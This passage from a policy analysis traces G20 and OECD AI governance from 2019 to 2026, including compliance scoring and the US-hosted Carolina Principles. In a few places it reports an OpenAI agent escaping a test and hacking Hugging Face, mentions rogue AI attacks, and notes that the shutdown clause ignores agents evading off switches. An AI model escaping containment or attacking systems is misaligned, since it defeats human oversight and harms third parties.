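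Some of these gaps reflect the date. In early 2019 most AI systems in commercial use did one job, such as detecting fraud or recommending films. In February, the month the OECD's experts finished meeting, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's. The ministers' list of challenges covered jobs, privacy, security, ethics, digital divides and the need for skills, but not a loss of human control.

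### Welcomed, not endorsed

Leaders met in Osaka on 28 and 29 June. In the G20's *Osaka Leaders' Declaration* (2019), they committed to a human-centered approach to AI and "welcomed" the AI principles, which they again called non-binding. In the declaration's next paragraph, they "endorsed" principles for infrastructure investment as "our common strategic direction and high aspiration". They also endorsed principles for protecting whistleblowers.

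So negotiators had a stronger verb available and did not use it for AI. They may have been hesitant about the text, or the officials who drafted each passage may only have had different habits. Observers tended to miss the difference. Angel Gurría, the head of the OECD, thanked leaders at the summit for their "endorsement", according to London Loves Business' *OECD supporting G20 policy priorities at Osaka summit*. The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) also wrote in its assessment of the summit that leaders had endorsed the principles, though it noticed that the declaration did not go into their specifics.

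In its list of Osaka commitments, the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted the human-centered approach as the commitment in this sentence and put the welcome for the principles in brackets. It is unclear what that approach requires of a government. The wording matches Society 5.0, the Japanese government's vision of a "human-centered future society", which the declaration mentions by name. Japan got its own slogan into the summit text, as presidencies often can when they write the first draft.

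### Why China and Russia could accept it

Under the principle on human-centered values, AI actors should respect human rights and "democratic values", along with privacy, equality and internationally recognised labour rights. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia all supported it. Several features of the text explain why they could do so without giving up much, although how much each feature mattered to them can only be inferred.

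The most obvious reason governments could agree on the principles is that they were not binding, which ministers wrote into their statement and leaders repeated. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a research summary published by the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, argues that non-binding agreements attract more participants because they include no penalty for non-compliance. The principles also assign duties to AI actors in general, a term the annex does not define. A government could therefore support them without accepting that they applied to its own use of AI, for instance in policing.

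The wording also left plenty of room for interpretation. Three of the five principles contain the phrase "appropriate to the context", and ministers said they would take "national needs, priorities and circumstances" into account. *Evolving with innovation* (2024), a post on the OECD's AI site, explains that the organisation avoided the word "ethics" because ethical values vary between cultures, and preferred more specific terms such as "fairness" and "transparency". But ideas of fairness also vary between cultures, and a Chinese official and a German one could both support "fairness" while meaning different things by it.

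It probably also helped that experts had already drafted the text. China and Russia had no vote on the OECD's version, but a mixed group of specialists wrote the first draft, which made it harder to dismiss as an American or Japanese proposal. The G20 did not have to negotiate each sentence from scratch, and a government that wanted changes would have had to reopen wording that 13 others had accepted. Japan also renamed the text, so China and Russia were supporting G20 principles "drawn from" the OECD's rather than signing up to the OECD's own.

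China had little reason to object to the substance either. Eight days after the Tsukuba meeting, an expert committee under its science ministry published eight principles for AI governance. They too covered fairness, privacy and shared responsibility, and they went further than the G20 text on one point, that AI should be controllable.

The same ministers agreed on a joint text on AI but had more difficulty with trade. The United States and China were raising tariffs on each other's goods in 2019, and the Japanese hosts dealt with these tensions in a separate chairs' statement. The agreement on AI shows how undemanding the principles were more than any special trust between governments on the subject.

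### The Osaka Track

Japan's other digital project in 2019 was "data free flow with trust", which Shinzo Abe, the prime minister, proposed at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January. He wanted governments to protect personal data, intellectual property and national security intelligence but to let anonymous medical, industrial and traffic data move freely, according to The Japan Times. If India requires vehicle data to stay in the country, for example, a carmaker that collects it there and analyses it in Japan must build a second data centre or give up the analysis.

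Every leader accepted a general version of the idea. The Osaka declaration includes the phrase "data free flow with trust" and adds that domestic and international legal frameworks should be respected, which protected governments that already restricted data. Leaders only "noted" the electronic commerce talks that some WTO members had begun earlier that year.

Japan wanted those talks to produce rules. Its trade minister, Hiroshige Seko, said the Tsukuba meeting had given "political impetus to promote rule-making at the WTO on e-commerce", according to Inside U.S. Trade's *Trade ministers make headway on digital economy policy ahead of G20 summit*. At Osaka, Abe launched a separate declaration, known as the Osaka Track, in which governments promised to seek substantial progress in the talks by the WTO ministers' meeting due in June 2020. Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, counted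 24 delegations that joined, some of them guests at the summit. The United States, China and Russia took part, but India, Indonesia and South Africa refused.

These three governments had more at stake than they did with the AI principles. WTO agreements are binding, and a member that breaks one can face a formal dispute. Since 2018, India had required payment companies to store Indian payment data inside the country, and an agreement on free data flows might have put that rule at risk. India and South Africa also objected to a group of WTO members negotiating new rules without a mandate from the whole membership.

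The Osaka Track did not deliver what Abe wanted. The pandemic forced the WTO to postpone the June 2020 meeting. The United States withdrew its support for rules on free data flows in 2023, and the text the talks produced in July 2024 contained no general commitment to let data cross borders.

The AI principles and the Osaka Track were put to the same members at the same summit, under the same chair, but joining the Osaka Track was a larger commitment. A government could support the AI principles without changing anything at home, whereas joining the Osaka Track meant promising to negotiate, by a set date, obligations that might conflict with its own laws. The AI text had also been through a long drafting process elsewhere, while the data talks had only just started and had no agreed text.

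Much discussion of AI in the G20 concentrates on the United States and China. Both joined the Osaka Track, but it still fell short of consensus because other members stayed out. Abe went ahead with those who were willing, which allowed the project to continue as an agreement among some members rather than a G20 commitment. A British proposal on AI safety could also fall short of consensus if developing countries thought it would limit their industries and bring them little benefit.

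### The OECD revises its text in 2024

The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covered generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. On 3 May 2024 it revised the principles, after the five-year report that the council had asked for in 2019 found them still relevant but in need of updating. According to the OECD (2024), 47 governments and other authorities adhered to the principles by then, now including the European Union.

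The most important change for AI safety is a new clause in the principle on robustness, security and safety. It says mechanisms should exist so that people can override, repair or safely take out of service AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". For example, if a company's AI agent for ordering supplies starts placing orders nobody wanted, staff should have a way to cancel the orders, correct the system or shut it down.

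Other changes extended the principles to cover deliberate misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose, and replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight". The OECD moved the passages on record-keeping and risk management to the accountability principle and expanded them. Developers should now work with their suppliers and users on risks where appropriate.

The shutdown clause is still weak. The words "as appropriate" qualify it, and it does not specify who must provide the mechanism or require anyone to show that it works before releasing a system. It also does not address the risk that a capable agent might copy itself elsewhere or get around an off switch. The OECD wrote in its post on the update that the principles address tangible risks such as cybersecurity and misuse "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which it studies in other ways. Even so, the clause added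 to an intergovernmental standard the idea that people must be able to stop an AI system, which the 2019 version had left out.

The G20 does not appear to have updated its own principles to match the OECD's revision. A 2026 copy of the OECD's Recommendation still mentions only the 2019 G20 text. The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) also describes the G20 principles in their original form, six months after the revision. Leaders have reaffirmed the principles since 2019, including at New Delhi in 2023, but doing so does not incorporate the OECD's later additions.

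This kind of lag is likely in a forum without staff. The OECD has a permanent committee instructed to review its text, whereas a G20 presidency that wanted the newer wording would have to reopen principles that members regard as settled. Until one does, the G20's safety principle will have no provision for shutting down an AI system, even though many G20 members have accepted one at the OECD.

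## 2020 to 2025: AI under six presidencies, and whether members kept their promises

Six countries chaired the G20 between 2020 and 2025, and most of them tied AI to an existing priority. Saudi Arabia connected it with the pandemic, Italy with small firms, Brazil with inequality and South Africa with African development. Leaders first used the word "safety" in their text on AI in 2023, under India, but they never agreed that anyone should test a model before releasing it. Researchers later checked whether members had kept their 2023 promise on AI and gave every member full marks, largely because the promise was easy to keep.

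### Saudi Arabia, Italy and Indonesia

Saudi Arabia wanted governments to show how they were applying the 2019 principles. Digital ministers met by video link in July 2020 and attached a collection of national policies to the G20's *Ministerial Declaration* (2020). These policies covered research funding, skills, innovation and trustworthiness. The presidency also hosted a dialogue on using trustworthy AI against the pandemic.

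In the text reposted by Eye of Riyadh, the ministers wrote that "we each commit to advance the G20 AI Principles", subject to national priorities. Leaders promised less that November. In the G20's *Leaders' Declaration* (2020), they said they would "continue to promote multi-stakeholder discussions to advance innovation and a human-centered approach" to AI and only took note of the national examples, in a sentence that does not mention safety. *The 2020 G20 Riyadh Summit Commitments* (Warren, 2020) counted 107 commitments in the declaration, only three of them on the digital economy.

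Two paragraphs earlier, the same leaders were much firmer about another new technology, stablecoins, which are private digital currencies designed to hold a steady value, for example against the dollar. They wrote that no "global stablecoin" should start operating until all the relevant legal, regulatory and oversight requirements were addressed. Facebook had announced one in 2019, and central banks feared losing some of their control over money.

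Many AI safety advocates want a similar rule for frontier models that would require developers to meet certain conditions before release. The comparison is limited because governments already licensed payment companies, and the FSB, the IMF and the international body on money laundering had all reported to the G20 on stablecoins. Nobody licensed AI models, and no international body had a similar mandate to study their dangers. Still, the G20 had agreed that a product should wait until regulators were ready for it, and leaders repeated the sentence in Rome a year later.

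Italy, the chair in 2021, wanted to help small firms use AI. At Rome that October, leaders promised to "advance the implementation of the G20 AI Principles" while considering the needs of small businesses and start-ups, according to the text on the G20 Research Group's site. They also welcomed a set of policy examples on the subject. The leaders' paragraph on AI again does not mention safety. In the closest passage, they said scientific research should be safe and take account of "the risks stemming from cutting-edge technologies", but this covers how research is conducted, not the products companies sell.

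Italy's more lasting contribution was to make the digital task force a permanent working group, a change that leaders welcomed. The G20 (2021) published the group's terms of reference as an annex to the digital ministers' declaration from Trieste. Later presidencies could bring AI to this group without first creating a forum for it.

Indonesia focused the working group in 2022 mainly on internet access, digital skills and cross-border data. Digital ministers met in Bali on 1 September, according to the G20 Research Group's *Ministers Responsible for the Digital Economy*. Leaders adopted a declaration at the Bali summit in November. *The Rio Summit's Solid Decision-Making Performance* (Kirton and Warren, 2024) counts 223 commitments in it. None seems to have been about AI, and Raina and Batra's summit-by-summit account of the G20's work on AI omits Bali.

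Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February made agreement on any subject harder that year. A South African official later recalled that finance ministers had relied on chair's statements since Indonesia's presidency (TimesLIVE, *G20 meeting of finance ministers ends with no communique absent delegates*, 2025). AI was also a less pressing subject before OpenAI released ChatGPT, two weeks after the Bali summit.

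### India: safety joins a list

India's main digital interest in 2023 was "digital public infrastructure", meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments, which India had built on a very large scale. At New Delhi in September, leaders welcomed a voluntary framework for such systems and India's plan for an online repository of them, and took note of India's proposal for an alliance to help poorer countries adopt them. Their declaration had one paragraph on AI, under the heading "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Responsibly for Good and for All".

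Leaders mentioned safety twice in that paragraph, which the G20 Research Group reproduces in full. They said they wanted to use AI for the public good "while protecting people's rights and safety". They then listed eleven matters that "must be addressed" for AI to be responsible, with safety sixth, between regulation and human oversight.

The list mixes things to protect (fairness and privacy), a problem (bias) and a possible remedy (regulation). Leaders did not name anyone who should address safety. They also did not define it, so a government worried about self-driving cars and one worried about AI-designed pathogens could each take the word to mean its own concern.

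Leaders made the operative commitment in the next sentence, promising to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI" in order to gain the benefits of AI, share them fairly and reduce the risks. They also reaffirmed the 2019 principles and said they would try to share information on ways of using AI. They promised to promote responsible AI for the United Nations' development goals, and said they would favour a "pro-innovation" approach to rules and governance that "maximizes the benefits and takes into account the risks".

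In that last phrase, "maximizes" suggests that the benefits come first, while a government that takes a risk into account may still decide to accept it. The wording suited a wide range of members. The European Union, which was then completing a law with strict duties for some AI systems, could argue that its law encouraged innovation by building trust. The United States could read the same phrase as support for having few rules.

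Elsewhere in the declaration, leaders endorsed the FSB's recommendations on regulating crypto-assets and asked the FSB to promote their consistent use worldwide. The paragraph on AI gives no organisation a similar task. The promise to hold further discussions therefore had no venue, agenda or deadline, and it was up to the next presidency whether to hold them.

### Brazil: inequality, workers and the United Nations

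Brazil continued them with a different emphasis. Its 2024 presidency concentrated on poverty and inequality, and its digital programme followed that theme. Ministers met in Maceió on 13 September and issued a declaration (G20, 2024) covering internet access, digital government, the integrity of information online, and AI "for inclusive sustainable development and inequalities reduction". They also reaffirmed the importance of "safety, resilience, security and trust", but in the digital economy as a whole rather than in AI specifically.

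Joint texts like this one had become hard to obtain. Brazil addressed the wars in Ukraine and Gaza in its own separate statement, so that ministers could agree on other subjects without settling their dispute over the wars. A presidency could try something similar with AI by leaving the most divisive questions out of the joint text.

Leaders met in Rio de Janeiro in November and kept much of India's wording. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Adopted G20 Rio de Janeiro Leaders' Declaration*, describes a commitment to a pro-innovation approach to AI. As in New Delhi, safety is one of several values the approach is meant to uphold, which also include human rights, transparency, fairness and accountability.

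Two additions reflect Brazil's priorities. Leaders called for international cooperation on AI through the United Nations and other forums, so that developing countries would have a say. They also welcomed G20 labour ministers' decision to establish guidelines for safe and trustworthy AI in the workplace.

The workplace guidelines are the most specific reference to safety in a leaders' AI text from these years, but they concern the safety of workers. They could help when an employer's software sets the pace of warehouse work so high that people get hurt, without affecting a model that can find weaknesses in a bank's computer systems. The sentence on the United Nations matters more for frontier AI because it bears on where governments should discuss it. Developing countries have more influence in a forum of nearly 200 countries than in one made up of the countries where the leading companies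 are based.

Blanchet (2024) wrote in *The role of social participation in the inclusion of Artificial Intelligence* that the Rio declaration made AI a central issue for sustainable development and human rights. The article appeared on the Brazilian presidency's own website, and "central" seems generous given that Kirton and Warren counted 174 commitments at Rio, on subjects from hunger to taxation. But Brazil did move the discussion towards who gains from AI, and South Africa moved it further in that direction.

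### South Africa widens the subject

South Africa's presidency had two bodies working on AI in 2025. The Digital Economy Working Group made "equitable, inclusive and just" AI its fourth priority in the issue note that opened its year (G20, *Digital Economy Working Group*, 2025). The presidency also created a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development, which had its own ministerial meeting.

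According to Research ICT Africa's *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* (2025), earlier presidencies had looked narrowly at privacy and security, but South Africa wanted to cover everything that goes into and comes out of an AI system. This included the treatment of workers who mine minerals for computer chips or label data, the energy and water that data centres use, and the effect of deepfakes on democracy.

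Research ICT Africa, a think tank, was one of the presidency's "knowledge partners", outside organisations that supply papers and run workshops. It therefore helped shape the agenda it describes. The British Foreign Office and a Canadian development agency paid for its work, so the United Kingdom was supporting the G20's discussion of AI two years before its own presidency.

Many of these are real harms, and some overlap with AI safety. Deepfakes, for instance, are a form of misuse. But the programme covered much more than the risks of frontier models, and each new topic gave some member another reason to object.

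### Why Cape Town ended with a chair's statement

Officials in the Digital Economy Working Group met in Cape Town from 22 to 25 September 2025 to negotiate a ministerial declaration line by line. *Building camels, not horses* (2025), Research ICT Africa's inside account, reports that governments tried to insert phrases that matched their domestic policies, with mixed success. Negotiators weakened much of the presidency's more ambitious language on human rights and marginalised communities, and often fell back on wording from earlier G20 texts.

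The United States did not attend in person. In a video statement at the start, it disagreed with substantial parts of the draft, said it saw little value in going through it line by line, and recommended that South Africa issue it as a chair's statement instead. The other delegations kept negotiating, and by the end of the week everyone present had accepted a joint text.

When ministers met four days later, on 29 September, the US representative "effectively vetoed the agreed text", in Research ICT Africa's words, and South Africa published it as a chair's statement. The think tank does not report which passages the United States opposed, so it is unclear how much the section on AI contributed to the objection.

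Even a ministerial declaration would not have been legally binding, so Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025) overstates the loss when it contrasts the result with "a binding commitment for the G20 as a whole". The political loss was that other members could no longer quote the text to a government that had agreed to it, and the next presidency had little reason to build on it.

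The presidency had also accepted weaker wording to win everyone's agreement, and that wording stayed when the agreement fell through. In principle, South Africa could then have restored its original draft, but doing so would have annoyed the governments that had spent four days negotiating the compromise. Research ICT Africa says there was no opportunity to put the lost provisions back.

The G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair's Statement* (2025) shows signs of this history. Most sentences begin with "the meeting" where a joint declaration would use "we", and the published version still contains a European Union comment about mismatched annexes.

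This statement comes closer to calling for tests of AI systems than any other G20 text from these six years. The meeting committed to address algorithmic bias and promote transparency, partly by encouraging experts to develop "evaluation frameworks and auditing mechanisms" to assess how AI systems perform in the real world throughout their lifecycle. A bank could use such an audit to learn whether its lending software treats applicants fairly. The passage does not cover tests for dangerous capabilities before release, but it implies that someone should check AI systems systematically. Every government in the room had agreed to it before the United States objected.

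### The task force's text

The task force's ministers met the next day, 30 September, and their meeting also ended with a chair's statement. Japan's economy ministry (METI) confirms that both documents are chair's statements in *G20 Digital Economy Ministers' Meeting and AI Task Force Ministers' Meeting Held* (2025).

The text, the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), is mostly about access and development. It covers these subjects:

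- data governance, including fair access to data and payment for those who own it
- AI in public services, and the skills civil servants need to use it
- international cooperation on research, with shared computing power and data
- deepfakes and false information
- data in local and indigenous languages
- an "AI for Africa" initiative, under which countries can volunteer money, training and computing power
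- a UNESCO facility that advises governments on AI policy

The meeting's text mentions safety mainly as a desired quality of AI. It calls for an AI landscape that is "fair, inclusive, safe, secure, trustworthy, responsible, ethical, and sustainable", and supports safe AI in the public sector. It mentions reducing risks but does not discuss dangerous capabilities, tests before release or the loss of human control. An annex lists "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves, among the challenges that governance must respond to, but does not explain why.

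The meeting also affirmed that each jurisdiction is entitled to develop, adopt and regulate AI, within international law. This reassures governments that fear outside interference, but it could also make a later safety agreement harder to reach, since a government could cite it to justify refusing common rules on testing.

Developing countries had good reasons to like the text. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the Cape Town meeting that the task force had dealt with key priorities of the G20's developing members, and that its work echoed a statement on AI governance by the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The association with BRICS is unlikely to have helped the text win US support, since President Trump had threatened in July 2025 to impose extra tariffs on countries that aligned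 with what he called the group's anti-American policies.

The task force shows what many G20 members wanted from a discussion of AI when one of them held the presidency: computing power, data, training and a say in the rules. A British presidency that offered them only restrictions on frontier models would be addressing a concern that few of them had raised.

### A leaders' declaration without the United States

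The Johannesburg summit opened on 22 November 2025 without American participation. According to SAIIA, the United States objected to South Africa's framing of climate and development. President Trump had also accused South Africa of persecuting its white Afrikaner minority, which the South African government denied. Neither complaint was about AI. The presidents of China, Argentina and Mexico also stayed away, but sent representatives.

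The other leaders adopted their declaration despite the American objection. In September, by contrast, South Africa had accepted that there was no consensus after an American representative at the ministers' meeting withheld consent. No American took part in November, and South Africa treated the agreement of those present as enough. The G20 has no written definition of consensus, so the decision depended on what the chair was prepared to claim and what the other members would support.

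Leaders welcomed the task force's work and reaffirmed the 2019 principles, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*. They also recalled their earlier commitments from New Delhi and Rio. South Africa recovered some of the backing it had lost in Cape Town, because leaders had now welcomed the task force's statement, which had committed nobody. But the United States, which has the most frontier developers, did not join them. It took over the presidency days later and excluded South Africa from its meetings in 2026.

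Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, counted 195 commitments at the Johannesburg summit. Five were on AI, and he called most of them "unambitious and focused on Africa". Shortly before the summit, its host had warned in a joint article with the leaders of Brazil and Spain that AI could deepen inequality.

Kirton compares the five with the 47 commitments on AI that G7 leaders, including Trump, had made at their summit in Canada five months earlier. He concludes that the governance of AI at the highest level depends on the G7. He was arguing for Canadian leadership in the G7, at a round table that Amazon's cloud computing business helped to organise. A count is also a poor measure of ambition, because a single promise to test frontier models would matter more than a dozen to encourage adoption.

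His own figures illustrate the problem. In 2018 the G7 made 24 commitments on AI, and he classifies 21 of them as dealing with risks. In 2025 it made 47, and only eight recognised any risk. The figures also suggest that the United States was willing to sign a long text on AI in 2025 if it was mostly about prosperity. The charge that the Johannesburg commitments focused on Africa is a criticism only if the G20 should have been doing something else, and the African Union mainly wanted computing power and training.

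### How researchers score a promise

Every year, the G20 Research Group tries to determine whether governments keep such promises. Its analysts identify the commitments in the leaders' declaration, select some to monitor, and search for what each member did in the following months. A member gets +1 if it complied fully, 0 if it complied partly, and −1 if it did not comply.

The group averages the scores and turns the result into a percentage. Because the average can range from −1 to +1, the conversion adds one, divides by two and multiplies by 100:

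percentage = (average + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report*, applied this scoring method to the promise to promote international cooperation and further discussions on AI governance. A member had to do both to score +1. Cooperation without discussions on governance earned 0, and a member that did neither would have received −1. Eighteen members scored +1 and two scored 0, so the average across the 20 members was 18 ÷ 20 = 0.90. Adding one and dividing by two gives 0.95, which was published as 95%.

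| Score | Interim report (to 19 May 2024) | Final report (to 10 October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| +1, full compliance | Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, European Union, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Korea, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States | The same 18 members, plus Argentina and Mexico |
| 0, partial compliance | Argentina, Mexico | None |
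| −1, no compliance | None | None |
| Average | +0.90 (95%) | +1.00 (100%) |

The African Union, then a new member, did not receive a score.

These percentages count partial compliance as half, so they are not the share of members that kept the promise. The interim figure was 95% because 18 of the 20 members (90%) complied fully and two partly. A score of 50% would result if all 20 complied partly, but also if ten complied fully and ten did nothing.

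The approach has some strengths. The group publishes its scoring rules and dated evidence for each member, so readers can see where a score came from. It also invites comments on its reports. It would probably identify a government that ignored a promise completely.

### Why everyone could score 100%

Members found it easy to comply with a promise this vague. It did not commit them to producing anything by a set date, and the scoring rules are generous. Under Raina and Batra's definitions, continuing an old effort can count as "promoting" something, and a verbal affirmation can count as action. Taking part in an international organisation is enough to show cooperation. A government could satisfy both halves of the promise by pursuing an international approach to AI that favours innovation, as long as it considered the risks.

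The analysts scored members only on cooperation and discussions, not on whether the risks became smaller. The sentence that leaders adopted includes reducing risks, but the analysts treated this as the aim behind the promise. A member could therefore have received +1 even if developers on its territory released more dangerous models than the year before.

Argentina's score shows how little a member had to do to earn credit. The interim report credited it for a seminar with a panel on AI and people with disabilities, a regional conference on AI and digital sovereignty, and its agreement to a UN General Assembly resolution on AI. Because the resolution passed by consensus, a government could earn credit just by going along with it. The analyst found the evidence strong on cooperation but weak on governance, even though the conference had discussed regional rules for AI.

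Argentina's score rose to +1 in the final report. The additional evidence included two steps from May 2024. On 2 May Argentina joined a group of countries that support a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, and on 17 May it took part in adopting a treaty on AI at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. Both steps came before the interim period closed on 19 May, so at least some of the improvement from 95% to 100% seems to come from a more thorough search by the researchers rather than a change in Argentina's behaviour. Mexico, the other member whose score rose, also took part in adopting the treaty.

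A three-point scale also hides differences between members. China, the United Kingdom and Argentina all ended with +1, although they have very different numbers of AI developers and did very different things. A British official could not use the score to identify which governments might support a stronger text in 2027.

The results also depend on which commitments the group assesses. It monitored nine of the 242 from New Delhi, only one of them about AI, and did not score the separate promises in the same paragraph to pursue a pro-innovation approach and to promote AI for development. For the Rome summit two years earlier, the contents of the G20 Research Group's *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (2022) list at least 21 assessed commitments, including one on AI. Published totals also differ. *The 2021 G20 Rome Summit Commitments* (Warren, 2021) put the Rome total at 225, while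 Kirton and Warren later gave it as 255.

A larger difficulty is that the score does not show why a government acted. Kirton reports that G7 members' compliance with their AI commitments averaged 92% across four assessments, and infers that what leaders promise together, "their governments then do back home". But governments tend to promise what they already plan to do. In June 2023, the United Kingdom announced that it would host an international summit on AI safety that autumn. The summit fits the scoring rules well, because it was clearly a way to further discussions on AI governance and it took place after the New Delhi declaration. The G20 cannot have caused it, however, because the British government had announced it three months before the leaders met.

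One way to look for an effect is to compare G20 members with other countries. On the evidence for Argentina, a member, there was no difference. Every country in the United Nations accepted the General Assembly resolution, including those whose leaders had not been in New Delhi. Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay, none of which belongs to the G20, joined Argentina in adopting the Council of Europe treaty. The declaration may still have encouraged some governments slightly, for instance by giving officials a sentence to cite when they asked their ministers for time or money. A compliance score cannot detect that kind of influence, which would be easier to see if members committed to something they were not already doing.

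## 2026: the United States narrows the agenda and wins the Carolina Principles

The United States dropped most of the G20's subjects in 2026 but kept AI. On 2 September, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, it won support for the Carolina Principles from the ministers who attended, including those of China and Russia. The principles encourage governments to fund research, help new technologies reach the market and rely on existing rules where they can. They do not mention AI by name and contain no commitment on AI safety.

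### A smaller G20

The US presidency cut the 21 working groups it inherited from South Africa to four, which NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* lists as growth and deregulation, energy abundance, innovation, and trade. The innovation group covers AI, other new technologies, and workers' skills. The Digital Economy Working Group is not on the list, even though Italy had made it permanent in 2021.

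US officials argued that the G20 had strayed from core economic questions into political "wedge issues" and broad development goals. They expected that having fewer groups would keep the talks on practical growth and tangible results. South Africa's review of the forum had also criticised the build-up of initiatives.

The cuts raised AI's standing. Under South Africa, AI had been one priority of one working group, supplemented by a temporary task force. In 2026, new technologies were one of three themes for the whole forum, and AI was the most prominent of those technologies.

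The administration also thought that too many people came to the summits. In 2025 a White House official spoke of trimming a guest list that had ballooned, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *US snubs IMF, World Bank chiefs from Trump's G-20 leaders summit*. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, referred to a "G100" (Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026, *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit*). The White House invited only the leaders of sovereign nations to Miami, which left out the heads of international organisations, including the United Nations, the IMF and the World Bank. The IMF and World Bank chiefs had long attended as guests, and Kristalina Georgieva had been to every annual leaders' summit since she took over the IMF in 2019.

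However, Reuters' *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026) reported that 34 countries were expected in Miami, far more than the G20's membership. The cuts to the guest list seem to have affected international organisations more than guest governments.

The staff of these organisations can still contribute, even though their heads are being kept away from the two-day summit. International organisations took part in the finance ministers' meeting at the end of August, according to the US Treasury's *G20 Chair's Statement* (2026). But the G20's most durable work, on financial regulation and corporate tax, began when leaders gave such bodies a mandate, and their heads will have less chance to ask for one in Miami.

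Excluding South Africa was a more serious step because the country is a G20 member. In April the United States did not accredit its finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, for a meeting of G20 finance chiefs, and it later left the country off the summit list. Tallberg's three ways of shaping an agenda do not include excluding a member, and an EU Council presidency cannot do so. A G20 host, however, controls accreditation, and an excluded government has no charter or court to appeal to. The other members could have refused to meet without South Africa, but they continued to attend.

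*G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) quotes two members of national delegations who complained in private about the sherpas' talks in Washington at the end of June. They said the United States had pressed to remove language on poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender from the draft declaration. It wanted to concentrate on immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and what it calls "fair trade". One of them said the Americans were treating the summit as a pretty backdrop for a photograph of President Trump with China's president, Xi Jinping.

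Both delegates spoke anonymously, and the White House and the State Department did not immediately respond. If the delegates' account is right, it weakens the administration's case, because immigration, crime and terrorism are not core economic questions either. The delegates did not list AI among the American priorities for the leaders' text, although it was central to the ministers' meeting two months later.

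Critics also see a conflict of interest in the plan to hold the summit at Trump National Doral, a golf resort that the president owns, according to Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump*. *Finale in Miami* (Brozus, 2026), a paper from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, calls the US presidency "disruptive".

### Two days in Chapel Hill

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, and Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, hosted the meeting of innovation ministers on 1 and 2 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia were due to appear in person. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke by video, The Indian Express reported. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) called this an unusual line-up for an intergovernmental meeting.

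Kratsios argued that governments "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem". This is sensible for many uses of AI. If a company sells software that reads X-rays, the agency that approves medical devices already knows how to ask whether it works and who is liable when it fails. The argument is weaker for frontier models, because the same model may read X-rays, write software and answer questions about chemistry, and no single agency is responsible for everything it can do.

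Huang urged governments to "regulate practical and actual harm, and not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm", Business Standard reported. He thinks companies, rather than public officials, are responsible for making their products safe. One reason to agree is that officials who write rules for hypothetical harms can easily target the wrong ones. But some harms were no longer hypothetical when he spoke. In July, an OpenAI agent had escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huang's approach would let a government respond to that incident only after it had happened. Nvidia also earns most of its money from companies that build and run AI, so it benefits when they can release models quickly.

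Zuckerberg asked countries not to restrict open-weight models, whose core files anyone can download and run. He too had a commercial interest, since he had been presenting Meta as a leader in such models. Many G20 members have their own reasons to agree with him. India, for example, wants open-source AI and fears that a few Western companies will control the best systems, according to NDTV Profit. But a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so any test for dangerous capabilities has to come before release.

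Musk complained that EU policy "inhibits progress". He also predicted that AI could enlarge the world economy by 20% to 30%, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom, which credited The Wall Street Journal. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked for simpler permits for data centres.

Hassabis instead called on the officials to set up safety tests for AI systems. InfoCom reports that he and Altman both said international standards and oversight were needed to deal with cyberattacks and other dangers. The heads of two frontier developers therefore asked for more than the governments put in their text. They may have been sincere, and they may also have expected large companies to cope with common tests more easily than small ones.

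Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, supported more innovation but pointed to new threats, including recent attacks by rogue AI models. She told Bloomberg after the meeting that "we think that we should work together" to prepare for such risks, but that agreement among so many countries was not easy. Canadian officials had similarly told Reuters that they would argue for a balance between innovation and "public trust and safety", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Tells G20 Governments to Back Off From Regulating AI*.

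These speeches probably had little effect on the text. Kratsios told reporters on the first afternoon that China had already signed the principles, though he did not give them a copy. The main bargaining must have taken place earlier, among officials.

China had two reasons to support the principles. That same week, a social media account linked to its state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI, and singled out Anthropic for keeping its most powerful models from China. The principles contained no safety commitments that could be used that way. China also had reason to avoid a quarrel, because Xi was due to discuss AI with Trump in Washington within weeks.

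The United States had its own commercial motive. Chinese open-weight models were gaining users among American companies. The Indian Express quotes Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, as saying the administration wanted to keep the rest of the world in the American "tech ecosystem".

### The three parts of the Carolina Principles

*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) lists 24 aims, grouped by the stages a technology passes through from research to everyday use. G20 ministers "support" the principles, the same verb ministers used for the G20 AI Principles in 2019. Each part begins with "We aim to", so a member could ignore an aim without breaking a promise to act.

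Part I, on discovery, has seven aims for governments, including investing in basic research, attracting private money to it, cutting the paperwork for grants and sharing useful results from projects that have ended. Few governments would object to any of these.

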